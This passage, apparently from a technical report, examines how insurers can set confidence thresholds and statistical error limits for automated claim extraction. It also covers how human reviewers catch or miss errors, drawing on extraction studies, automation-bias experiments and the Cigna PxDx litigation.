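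This seems reasonable for small payments but is much harder to defend for refusals, because a customer's chance of a wrong refusal would depend on how many other people had storm damage that week. Lonkar is stricter, setting limits on both critical errors and the share of cases that staff can review. If no threshold satisfies both, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing, and the insurer isn't allowed to relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The insurer can't add reviewers on the day of a storm, but it can hire more over a year, and a permanent backlog of worthwhile reviews means it employs too few.

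The choice of reviewer can also affect the cost of errors. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) assigned possible fraud cases among nine analysts based on each analyst's likely errors and workload, and on the different costs of the two kinds of mistake. This lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts were simulated, so it is unclear how much an insurer would gain with real ones.

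### One threshold or several

Using a single threshold for all claims can waste reviews, though it is simple to explain. Suppose an insurer has 900 small claims, where an error costs 100 dollars, and 100 large ones, where an error costs 5,000 dollars. In each group, half the claims have a calibrated confidence score of 0.93 and half have 0.99. Each review costs 6 dollars, and reviewers miss 30% of errors.

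| Rule | Reviews | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | $23,600 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | $13,080 |
| One threshold, 0.95 | 500 | $12,145 |
| Separate thresholds, 0.914 and 0.998 | 100 | $10,200 |

With separate thresholds, the insurer passes all the small claims and reviews all the large ones. This costs less in total than the best single threshold and requires a fifth as many reviews.

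Thresholds should also vary by field if a reviewer can check one field at a time, with the strictest for critical fields. The type of decision matters at least as much. Wrongly paying $107.20 costs the insurer money, while wrongly refusing to pay $2,000 costs the claimant, even if both decisions depend on the same diagnosis code. Roots suggests looser thresholds for simple policy changes and stricter ones for large commercial property claims, which fits the rule, but gives no numbers.

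The insurer can put the loss for each case into the formula and let the software calculate the threshold, so it doesn't have to maintain a long table of thresholds. But it needs to know that the scores are calibrated for large claims as well as small ones, and large claims usually have the fewest checked examples.

### Why 90% has no general justification

Many companies take their threshold from a vendor. AWS's *Best Practices*, the guide to Amazon's document-reading service Textract, says that the best threshold depends on the application. It says archives of handwritten notes might use a threshold as low as 50%, while financial decisions might require "90% or higher". People who quote the 90% tend to leave out these qualifications, and the guide doesn't derive the figure from any costs.

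Under the formula, a threshold of 0.90 is right when an error costs about 86 dollars, assuming a review costs 6 dollars and misses 30% of errors. If errors cost less, the threshold sends too many cases to review, and if they cost more, it sends too few. This holds only if a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being right.

Docsumo's *Human-in-the-Loop Review*, an article by another software vendor, gives example thresholds of 0.90 for a bank account, 0.85 for an invoice amount and 0.75 for a purchase order number. It puts the cost of a review at 0.50 to 1.50 dollars. At one dollar per review and the same miss rate, 0.90 makes sense for a bank account only if an error costs about 14 dollars. But the article opens with a payment that goes to the wrong account and is never recovered. If that payment were 5,000 dollars, the threshold would have to be 0.9997.

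Docsumo recommends finding the threshold with the lowest total cost of reviews and missed errors, which is sound. Its staffing advice is less reliable. The article says idle reviewers mean the threshold is too high, but fields below the threshold go to reviewers, so idle reviewers suggest it may be too low. The article also gives 5% to 15% as the typical share of insurance claims to escalate, without a source.

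Setting a different threshold for each field doesn't guarantee good thresholds either. In one tutorial, AWS sends a form to a human reviewer if the confidence score is below 99% for the mailing address or below 90% for any other field. That could suit a company that posts cheques. For the outpatient claim, the amount should have the higher threshold, because the payment depends on the amount and not on the address.

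Some published percentages are accuracy targets for a whole model, not thresholds for individual values. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* recommends that a custom model's estimated accuracy after training be 80% or higher, and close to 100% for financial or medical records. An insurer that used 80% as its threshold for paying claims would be applying this whole-model target to a single invoice. If a review costs 6 dollars and misses 30% of errors, that threshold would be right only if an error cost about 43 dollars.

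## Putting a statistical limit on unreviewed errors

An insurer that can't estimate what its errors cost can instead set a maximum rate of unreviewed errors, say 1%, and look for the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the rate within that limit.

An insurer sees errors only in the claims it has checked, so it never knows the true error rate. Suppose it checks 300 claims that passed a threshold and finds two errors, or 0.7%. A system that gets 2% of claims wrong would do at least that well in about 6% of such tests. The insurer therefore can't promise that the true error rate is 0.7%, but it can calculate a limit that the rate probably doesn't exceed.

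### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the 300 claims contain no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The insurer can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. It can't rule out 0.9%, because a system with that rate would produce a clean sample 6.6% of the time. The upper confidence limit is the highest rate the test can't rule out, here 0.99%.

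For k errors in n cases, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is the error rate at which the chance of finding k errors or fewer is exactly 5%. If the test finds no errors, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. As Lonkar points out, this is never zero, however many cases the insurer checks. With no errors in about 3,000 cases, the limit is 0.1%. With four errors in 1,000, it is about 0.9%, more than twice the observed rate of 0.4%.

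| Errors found | Cases needed to show at most 1% | Cases needed to show at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 4 | 913 | about 9,200 |
| 10 | about 1,700 | about 17,000 |

A larger sample can give a good system a better chance of passing the test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 cases has only a 22% chance of containing no errors, so the insurer would usually fail to show that the system meets the 1% limit. With 913 cases and up to four errors allowed, the chance of passing rises to about 52%.

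Only claims that pass the threshold count towards these numbers. If half of all claims pass, a random sample of 6,000 yields about 3,000 that count. But the software can score every claim before anyone checks it, so the insurer can save work by checking only those above the lowest threshold it would consider.

### Learn-Then-Test

An insurer usually wants to compare several thresholds, and each test has up to a 5% chance of approving one whose true error rate is too high. With five thresholds, the chance of approving at least one bad threshold could be as high as 25%.

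Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a general procedure that corrects for this. Applied to claims, it works as follows:

1. People establish the correct result for a random sample of past claims that nobody used to build the score.
2. The insurer lists the candidate thresholds and fixes its error limit and the certainty it wants.
3. For each candidate, it counts the claims that pass and the errors among them.
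4. It tests whether the upper confidence limit is within the error limit, with a correction for the number of candidates.
5. It uses the lowest threshold that succeeds. If none does, it reviews everything.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidate thresholds. With five thresholds, each must meet the limit with 99% certainty. Alternatively, the insurer can test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the insurer can't approve any bad threshold without first approving the earliest bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

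Here is a made-up test of 4,000 claims with an error limit of 1%.

| Threshold | Claims that pass | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit, 95% certainty | Upper limit, 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.63% | 0.84% |
| 0.99 | 1,600 | 6 | 0.38% | 0.74% | 0.91% |
| 0.98 | 2,200 | 13 | 0.59% | 0.94% | 1.09% |
| 0.95 | 2,800 | 22 | 0.79% | 1.12% | 1.27% |
| 0.90 | 3,200 | 40 | 1.25% | 1.62% | 1.79% |

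An insurer that looked only at observed error rates would choose a confidence threshold of 0.95 and automate 70% of claims. For the same claims and software, testing thresholds in order leads to a threshold of 0.98 and an automation rate of 55%, while Bonferroni's correction leads to 0.99 and 40%.

When thresholds are tested in order, starting with the strictest, the first one has to pass several hundred claims. If it passes only 200, even a result with no errors can't show an error rate below 1%, and the procedure stops at once. In a test on images, Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped thresholds that passed fewer than 25 cases, but their error limit was 15%.

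The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the claims. If many insurers ran the test properly, at most one in 20 would get a threshold whose true error rate was over the limit, but no insurer could tell whether it was one of them.

The 1% limit is also an average over all the claims that pass the threshold. It would be met if 900 claims passed with an error rate of 0.1% and 100 passed with an error rate of 9%. Under the cost rule, if a review costs 6 dollars and misses 30% of errors, a person should review the second group when an error costs more than about 95 dollars. An insurer can combine the two methods by ranking claims by expected loss and testing cut-offs on that ranking. Learn-Then-Test can also limit the average loss instead of a count of errors if the loss has a known maximum, which a cap on automatic payments would set.

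### What conformal prediction promises instead

Conformal prediction is a related method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. It uses checked cases to make the sets large enough that, for example, at least 98% of them contain the right answer. If a receipt shows "184.00", the set of possible labels for that amount might be {subtotal, total}. An insurer could accept a value when its set has one member and send the rest to a person.

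But the 98% applies to all the sets together, not to those with one member. If 70% of sets have one member, and every miss falls among them, 2.9% of the accepted values are wrong. Wang, Duan and colleagues give a similar reason in *COIN* for preferring an upper confidence limit on the errors among accepted answers: a set can contain the right answer along with wrong ones, which is little use to someone who needs a single answer.

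In *Beyond Accuracy*, Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026) tried conformal prediction on WildReceipt, a public collection of receipts photographed with phones. The LayoutLMv2 model assigned each word to a field, such as the date or the total. The researchers used 100 receipts to determine the size of the prediction sets and 472 to test them.

When 98% of sets had to contain the right label, 70% of them had only one label, and 98.3% of those labels were right. At 99%, only 8.36% of sets had one label. At 99.5%, none did, and the average set contained 12 labels. Rombach and Mehdiyev consider 99% a reasonable balance, but an insurer that accepted only single-label sets would then send more than 90% of words to a person. The guarantee would also be weak for the words it accepted, because if 1% of all sets miss the right label, up to 12% of the single-label sets could be wrong.

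The results also varied by field, with the right label in the set for 99.5% of product prices but only 94.0% of subtotals and 93.1% of tips. About 41% of receipts had at least one word whose set lacked the right label. None of these figures includes misread digits, because the model only had to assign each word to a field.

### The OCBC study

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply Learn-Then-Test to extraction from financial documents. They work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and wanted to approve extracted values without review. Their system computes 34 signals in three groups and combines them with LightGBM, a decision-tree predictor similar to the one in ExtractConf.

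The 11 perception signals indicate whether the value is legible. They include image sharpness around it, print size, the difference between the model's value and the OCR text, and the model's stated confidence. The 15 layout signals compare the value's position with where that field usually appears. The software retrieves the 50 past documents with the most similar text layout for this comparison, and measures positions relative to the nearest label. The eight validation signals cover formats, checksums and arithmetic, and whether a second model returned the same value.

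In one example of what layout adds, Gemini gave the issue date of a broadcast confirmation as 08/06/2020, with a stated confidence of 0.995. The correct date was 07/21/2020, and Gemini had taken the printer's time stamp from the footer. The text was legible, but issue dates rarely appear in footers, and the system scored the value at 0.083.

The researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 500 real invoices from the DocILE collection, 200 synthetic invoices from FATURA, and 200 advertising order forms from VRDU. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for Qwen and the second for Gemini. In the rows for both models, the system kept whichever model's value had the higher score. The last three columns show the percentage of fields that passed at each error limit.

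| Documents | Source of the score | AUROC | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | Stated confidence | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.6 / 0.1 | 12.2 / 0.6 |
| | Three groups of signals | 0.911 / 0.908 | 20.7 / 21.4 | 39.3 / 42.6 | 58.0 / 61.1 |
| | Signals and both models | 0.915 | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic invoices | Stated confidence | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.1 / 7.0 | 0.4 / 18.1 |
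| | Three groups of signals | 0.990 / 0.996 | 62.4 / 66.6 | 66.3 / 70.5 | 74.8 / 79.5 |
| | Signals and both models | 0.997 | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| Order forms | Stated confidence | 0.597 / 0.550 | 1.5 / 0.1 | 2.9 / 0.1 | 10.4 / 0.2 |
| | Three groups of signals | 0.921 / 0.934 | 25.7 / 35.9 | 60.5 / 66.9 | 78.7 / 79.7 |
| | Signals and both models | 0.928 | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

Agreement across five runs of the same model did no better than stated confidence. Its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.73, and it never let more than 1.4% of fields skip review, even when the allowed error rate was 20%. The combined signals did much better.

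The automation rates look low partly because the models got only 52% to 64% of fields right before any filtering. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum for the share of cases that must go to review when the overall error rate μ is above the limit α:

minimum share reviewed = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

This minimum assumes a perfect score that sends only errors to a person. Qwen got 48.3% of the fields on real invoices wrong, so with a limit of 10%, at least 42.6% of them needed review and at most 57.4% could pass. The system passed 39.3%. On the synthetic invoices, it passed 66.3% of Qwen's values and the maximum was 66.9%. A better score could therefore add at most 0.6 percentage points, and the bank would need a better extractor to automate more than that.

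A looser error limit can raise the automation rate without any benefit, because the extra values it approves may be mostly wrong. On the synthetic invoices, raising the limit from 5% to 20% let through another 12.4% of Qwen's values. Nearly all the correct values had already passed at 5%, so if that limit held, more than nine in ten of the extra values were wrong.

Even the strictest limit in the study is too loose for paying claims. If each of the four critical fields on the outpatient claim were wrong 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 19% of claims would contain an error. At 10% per field, about 34% would. Passing 28.1% of fields also doesn't mean that 28.1% of invoices skip review, because every critical field on an invoice has to pass. Jin and colleagues report no results for a limit of 1%. They also say that errors stay within the limit "at confidence 1−δ" but don't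 give the value of δ they used, so readers can't tell whether the confidence was 95% or 60%.

### Ten fields from one receipt are not ten tests

The sample sizes above assume that test cases are independent, but fields from the same document aren't, because their errors tend to cluster. Lonkar warns that this also applies to invoices from the same supplier.

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured the effect of clustering in 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the OCR text of 800 receipts. The model got 49% of the fields right. Clustering roughly halved the effective sample size, so 1,000 fields provided about as much information as 500 independent ones. At that ratio, finding no errors in 300 fields would show only that the error rate is below about 2%, not 1%.

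He randomly split the receipts into calibration and test halves 40 times and set a limit of 10%. The table compares four guarantees using the same simple type of score.

| Promise | Fields that passed | Errors among them | Splits with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% errors on average over many tests | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| At most 10% with 90% certainty, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
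| The same, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| At most 10% with 90% certainty, with each receipt as one case | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first promise holds only on average, but an insurer sets its threshold once, and in about a third of the splits the threshold let through too many errors. A better score raised the automation rate under this kind of promise to 31.8%, but the error rate then exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits. Some methods sold as "conformal risk control" provide only this average guarantee, so a buyer should ask which kind the vendor means.

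The last guarantee is the only one whose assumptions fit real documents, but 800 receipts were too few to meet it consistently. In 19 of the 40 splits, no threshold qualified and every field needed review. The guarantee limits the average error rate per receipt, so it doesn't ensure that 90% of receipts are free of errors.

Rombach and Mehdiyev's study has the same problem. They count the 4,074 words on their 100 calibration receipts as 4,074 calibration points and say this is enough. If words on the same receipt tend to be wrong together, they provide less evidence than 4,074 independent points would.

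Gurram also shows the harm in using the same data to build the score and choose the threshold. With a flexible predictor and a 10% error limit, this shortcut passed a tempting 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of splits. Splitting the calibration receipts between the two tasks lowered the error rate to 9.2% and the share of fields that passed to 26.6%.

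### An average limit can hide a bad group

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026), GPT-4.1 extracted facts such as drug names, conditions and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels. Of the 110,664 facts that had a confidence score and were checked, 97.7% were correct. With a 5% limit on unreviewed errors and a single confidence threshold for all facts, every fact could pass without review.

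But only 74.3% of the facts from the sections on use in children were correct. Under the common threshold, more than a quarter of the facts that passed from those sections would have been wrong, even though the overall error rate would still have been 2.3%. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each section, no threshold met the limit for use in children, so all those facts went to review. The separate thresholds also sent to review 59.8% of the facts about drug interactions and 41.5% of those about contraindications (reasons not to take the drug).

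The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extract findings from 100 chest X-ray reports, which are closer to the records that life insurers read. Doctors had already marked the correct answers. With a 5% limit on unreviewed errors, every finding from both models needed review. At 10%, 59.3% of GPT-4.1's findings and 19.6% of Llama's needed review. When the researchers set separate limits by category, every uncertain finding from both models needed review. A typical mistake was to record a condition as definitely present when the doctor had written that it "cannot be excluded", which could lead an underwriter to charge someone more.

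The X-ray test also missed its target error rate of 10%. Shrestha and Kim describe their method as a guarantee, but 12.4% of the findings that passed for GPT-4.1 were wrong, as were 13.0% for Llama. They chose the lowest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 10% in the calibration data, without an upper confidence limit. The same method picked a threshold of 0.95 in the made-up test of 4,000 claims. The overshoot isn't surprising with only 100 reports to divide between calibration and testing.

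Separate limits for each group require more checking. To show an error rate below 1% in each of five groups, an insurer needs at least 299 error-free cases per group, or 1,495 in all. To be 95% confident that all five limits hold, it needs 459 per group, or 2,295 in all. In Gurram's tests, separate thresholds raised the automation rate on the hard receipts but lowered it on an easier set of forms. A common threshold already worked on those forms, and splitting the sample only weakened the evidence. An insurer that owes each group of customers a low error rate still has to test each group, even when a common threshold would automate more.

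### When the answer key is wrong

A statistical limit on errors covers only what the checkers counted as errors. Jin and colleagues treat two dates as equal if they share at least two components, such as the month and the year. As written, that rule accepts 13 March 2026 as a correct reading of 12 March 2026. The rule handles different date formats well, but if cover began on 13 March and the system misread a 12 March visit as 13 March, the insurer would pay for a visit made before cover began, and the test would record no error.

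In the drug label study, another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the facts as correct or incorrect. If both models make the same mistake, the study counts the error as a correct fact. The X-ray results are more trustworthy in this respect because they rest on doctors' annotations.

Labels can also count correct readings as errors. Gurram had three people check 149 fields that had passed under a 10% limit, and they found only two errors, or 1.3%. He explains the gap by noting that 21% of the errors his software had flagged on receipts were correct readings, but correcting for that would only lower a rate of 9.7% to about 7.7%. Perhaps the false alarms were concentrated among the high-scoring values, where a flagged error is more likely to be a mistake in the label.

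When the error limit is very low, the checker's own mistakes matter too. Garza and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.29% for one person typing values from a form, nearly three times a limit of 0.1%. If the checker types each value without seeing the software's answer, most of the checker's mistakes will show up as disagreements, which a second person can resolve. If the checker only confirms the value on the screen, any software errors they miss will make the software look more accurate than it is.

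### Testing decisions instead of fields

The limit also assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases. A new hospital chain, upload app or model version can make that assumption false, and the insurer will notice only if it keeps checking for errors. Jin and colleagues note that their layout signals help least with templates that are new to the system. They expect such documents to be rare at a bank and to go to review. A travel insurer that receives bills from clinics all over the world has less reason to expect them to be rare.

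All four extraction studies counted errors in fields, words or single facts, but an insurer that wants to limit wrong payments should count errors by claim. It runs each sampled claim through the whole gate, has people work out the correct payment, and counts one error if the automated payment differs. This accounts for errors that cluster within a claim and ignores those that don't affect the payment. If 300 independent claims pass the gate and every payment is right, the insurer has shown with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its unreviewed claims end in a wrong payment.

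Refusals need a separate test. If 2% of automated decisions are refusals, a sample of 300 decisions would contain about six. Even if all six were correct, the true share of refusals that are wrong could still be as high as 39%. To lower that limit to 1%, the insurer would have to check about 300 refusals and find no errors.

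## What human review catches and misses

Claims that don't qualify for an automated decision go to a human reviewer. Reviewers make mistakes too, although insurers often present them as the safeguard. An insurer should measure reviewers' error rates as it measures the software's.

### Twenty errors in 1,000 cases

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 invoice amounts, 20 of which are wrong. They correct 14 and approve the other six, so the reviewer miss rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. They also make false corrections, changing a correct amount to a wrong one. If they do this to one correct amount in 200, they introduce about five errors among the 980 correct amounts.

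| | 20 wrong amounts | 980 correct amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes the amount | 14 corrected | 5 spoiled |
| Reviewer approves the amount | 6 missed | 975 still correct |

The reviewers caught 70% of the errors, but the error rate only fell from 2% to 1.1%, or 11 wrong amounts in 1,000, because they also changed some correct amounts to wrong ones. If they did this to 1.4% of the correct amounts, they would add as many errors as they removed.

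Lonkar recommends counting four outcomes: errors corrected, errors accepted, correct values changed, and ambiguous cases passed to someone else. The insurer also needs a rule for when a reviewer replaces one wrong value with another. It makes sense to count that as a miss, because the customer still gets the wrong amount.

The 30% is made up, as in the cost examples. Researchers often have to assume a figure too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on American food aid, assumes that staff successfully correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When staff review only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target if that rate is 60%, and 21 do if it is 100%. The unsuccessful corrections still take up staff time.

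### How well people check AI output

The closest experiments come from courts, medicine and research rather than from insurance staff, so they are more useful for identifying what can go wrong in a claims department than for estimating how often it will.

In a default judgment, a court rules against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. A reviewer still has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements, such as showing who owns the debt. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used an AI assistant that cited its sources were 6.0% more accurate on average than people working alone, and more than 25% faster. Most of the gain was in precision (the share of their positive findings that were right), and there was no sign that they missed more of what they should have found.

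This is good evidence that AI can help a reviewer. But an average gain doesn't measure how people did on the cases where the AI was wrong, which determine the miss rate. A reviewer could become faster and more accurate overall while approving nearly every mistake the AI makes.

Results were less encouraging for AI scribes, which write up a doctor's notes from a consultation. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor preprint by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If all of those errors were real and included the ones the clinicians found, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. The true share may be lower, because the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms and the vendor has an interest in the result. If a review costs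 $6 and an error costs $200, a 75% miss rate would lower the confidence threshold for acting without review from 0.957 to 0.88.

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier studies, copy values out of long documents, much as claims clerks do. Usually two people do this independently and then resolve their differences. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues compared the output of two AI tools, Elicit and ChatGPT, with data that two people had extracted. The tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and a combination of the two, and invented seven values, or 4% of the data. Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that AI replace the second extractor, with a person comparing its values with the first extractor's. The study measured the tools' accuracy but not how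 many of the invented values that person would catch.

### When the software answers first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Reviewers may follow a wrong suggestion, as when a reviewer sees 784.00 on the screen, glances at a blurred invoice and reads 784.00 there too. They may also overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when an underwriter trusts a summary that leaves out a heart condition.

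Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy, even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

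A claims handler with a clear invoice should do far better than the radiologists did, because comparing two printed numbers is much easier than judging a shadow on a scan. The radiologists' task is closer to underwriting, where someone has to decide whether "cannot be excluded" in a hospital letter amounts to a diagnosis. Reading handwriting and blurred photos falls between the two in difficulty, and a confidence gate tends to send these documents to reviewers.

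Some errors are also much easier for reviewers to notice than others. Almost anyone would notice a garbled date like the "7/0z018" in Anvari's test, but not the plausible date the language model turned it into. As language models improve, more of the remaining errors will probably look plausible, so a miss rate measured on an older system could be too low for a newer one.

### Why people miss rare errors

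Reviewers who have seen 499 correct amounts in the last 500 will find it hard to look at the next one as though it might be wrong. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, in which volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

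Better software can therefore make reviewers miss a larger share of errors. The total number of missed errors can still fall, because 7% of 500 errors is 35, while 30% of 10 is three. But an insurer that measured its reviewers' miss rate when the software was poor, and assumed the same rate after an upgrade, would underestimate how many errors get through.

How well the luggage result applies to insurance depends on the type of review. An underwriter looking for one important line in 90 pages searches much as the volunteers did. A claims handler comparing one highlighted date with one extracted date hardly has to search, though boredom could still be a problem.

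A gate can partly offset the effect. In the earlier calibration example, 6% of all 1,000 amounts were wrong, but 26% of those with the lowest score were. Reviewers who see only the low-scoring amounts find an error in about one in four, which gives them a reason to keep looking. Sending them every amount as a precaution would lower the error rate among the amounts they review to 6% and might make them miss a larger share of the errors.

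Reviewers can also check less for a rational reason, because checking is less likely to be worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing figures from company statements. Its instructions said that looking up a line took 3 minutes and that a missed error counted as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, though not in the way their theory predicted. People may behave differently, but a claims handler with a daily target faces a similar calculation.

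### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a review process that the American health insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed procedure medically necessary. Cigna pays if it is, and otherwise a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signs the refusal.

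According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or about 45 doctors working full time for the two months. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. PxDx made refusals cheap too. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would cause 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna estimated in another document that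 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

In a press release, Cigna (2023) called this portrayal of PxDx inaccurate. On a page of what it calls key facts, Cigna says that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of those claims, and has medical directors review the ones where the codes don't match. It also says that patients have already had their treatment and that doctors can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code. The 94% doesn't contradict ProPublica's figure. If the other 6% were the 300,000 refusals, PxDx would have handled about five million claims in those two months.

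Cigna also denies using an algorithm, and repeated this in its answer to a lawsuit by patients (Cigna, 2025). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other. It said medical directors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

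The patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, but the court rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also wrote that doctors allegedly couldn't oversee the algorithm at 1.2 seconds per request.

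At that stage, a court must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and found that three of the six plaintiffs had not been refused through PxDx. It let the other three proceed with claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members, and two of them with claims that it broke California law. Whether the law counts a decision as human is a separate question from whether a review catches errors.

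The case is still open. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported on 30 October that the plaintiffs had asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members. Under a timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. The trial is currently scheduled for November 2027.

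#### A review that can't change the outcome

Even with enough time, a reviewer can miss an extraction error if the original document isn't on the screen. PxDx starts from codes that doctors submit, but suppose an insurer's software extracted the diagnosis from a scanned bill and misread it. A reviewer who sees only the extracted code, the procedure and the coverage policy will confirm that they don't match, and could then refuse the claim because the mistake is visible only on the bill.

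A human review is nominal when a person signs off on a decision but sees nothing that could lead to a different one. To change the outcome, a reviewer needs evidence that could show the software is wrong, enough time to read it, and the authority to overrule the result.

One of ProPublica's cases illustrates the first requirement. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no deficiency before the test, even though the test had revealed that he had one. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

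A successful appeal suggests that the first review missed something. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions. But that rate doesn't measure how often reviewers miss something, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and Cigna says its doctors may reverse a refusal because the appeal contains new information. If only 5% of people appeal, someone would have to check the other 95% of refusals to find out what reviewers missed in them.

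### Making review more effective

The simplest improvement is to show the relevant part of the document next to the extracted value. Lonkar would also show the exact printed characters, any conversion the software applied, the confidence score and the results of consistency checks. For systematic reviews, *GUEST* (2026) recommends asking AI tools for a quotation or page reference with every value. Participants in the default judgment experiment also had citations, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the citations.

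Highlighting the part of a document that a value came from can mislead a reviewer. If the software takes the subtotal of 230.00 for the total and highlights the subtotal, the reviewer sees the same number in the extracted field and on the invoice, and approves it. The screen should show enough of the invoice to include the labels and the real total. If the software misses a diagnosis in a medical record, it has nothing to highlight, so the reviewer also needs to know which pages the software covered.

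In an independent reading, the reviewer types the amount from the invoice before seeing the software's answer, so that answer can't influence the reading. Suppose the software gets 1% of amounts wrong and the reviewer gets 0.29% wrong, like the single typists in Garza and colleagues' study. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about three amounts in 100,000, and in some of those cases their answers will differ and trigger a second look. The real figure will be higher when a confusing layout causes both to make mistakes. Typing takes longer than clicking "approve", so an insurer might require independent readings only for critical fields and for every proposed refusal.

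Reviewers also need a workload that leaves them time to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it could look up no lines, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An insurer can time a careful check of each type of case and set the daily volume accordingly. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. An insurer could also count missed errors on such scorecards, so that it doesn't reward speed alone.

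The system should record what each reviewer did. Lonkar lists the action, the time, a reason code and any later correction. The reason code matters because "wrong amount" and "changed the date format" are both overrides, but only the first is evidence of an extraction error.

### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of reviewed values that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive.

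| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | 5 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Errors left after review | 1 | 16 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 20 |

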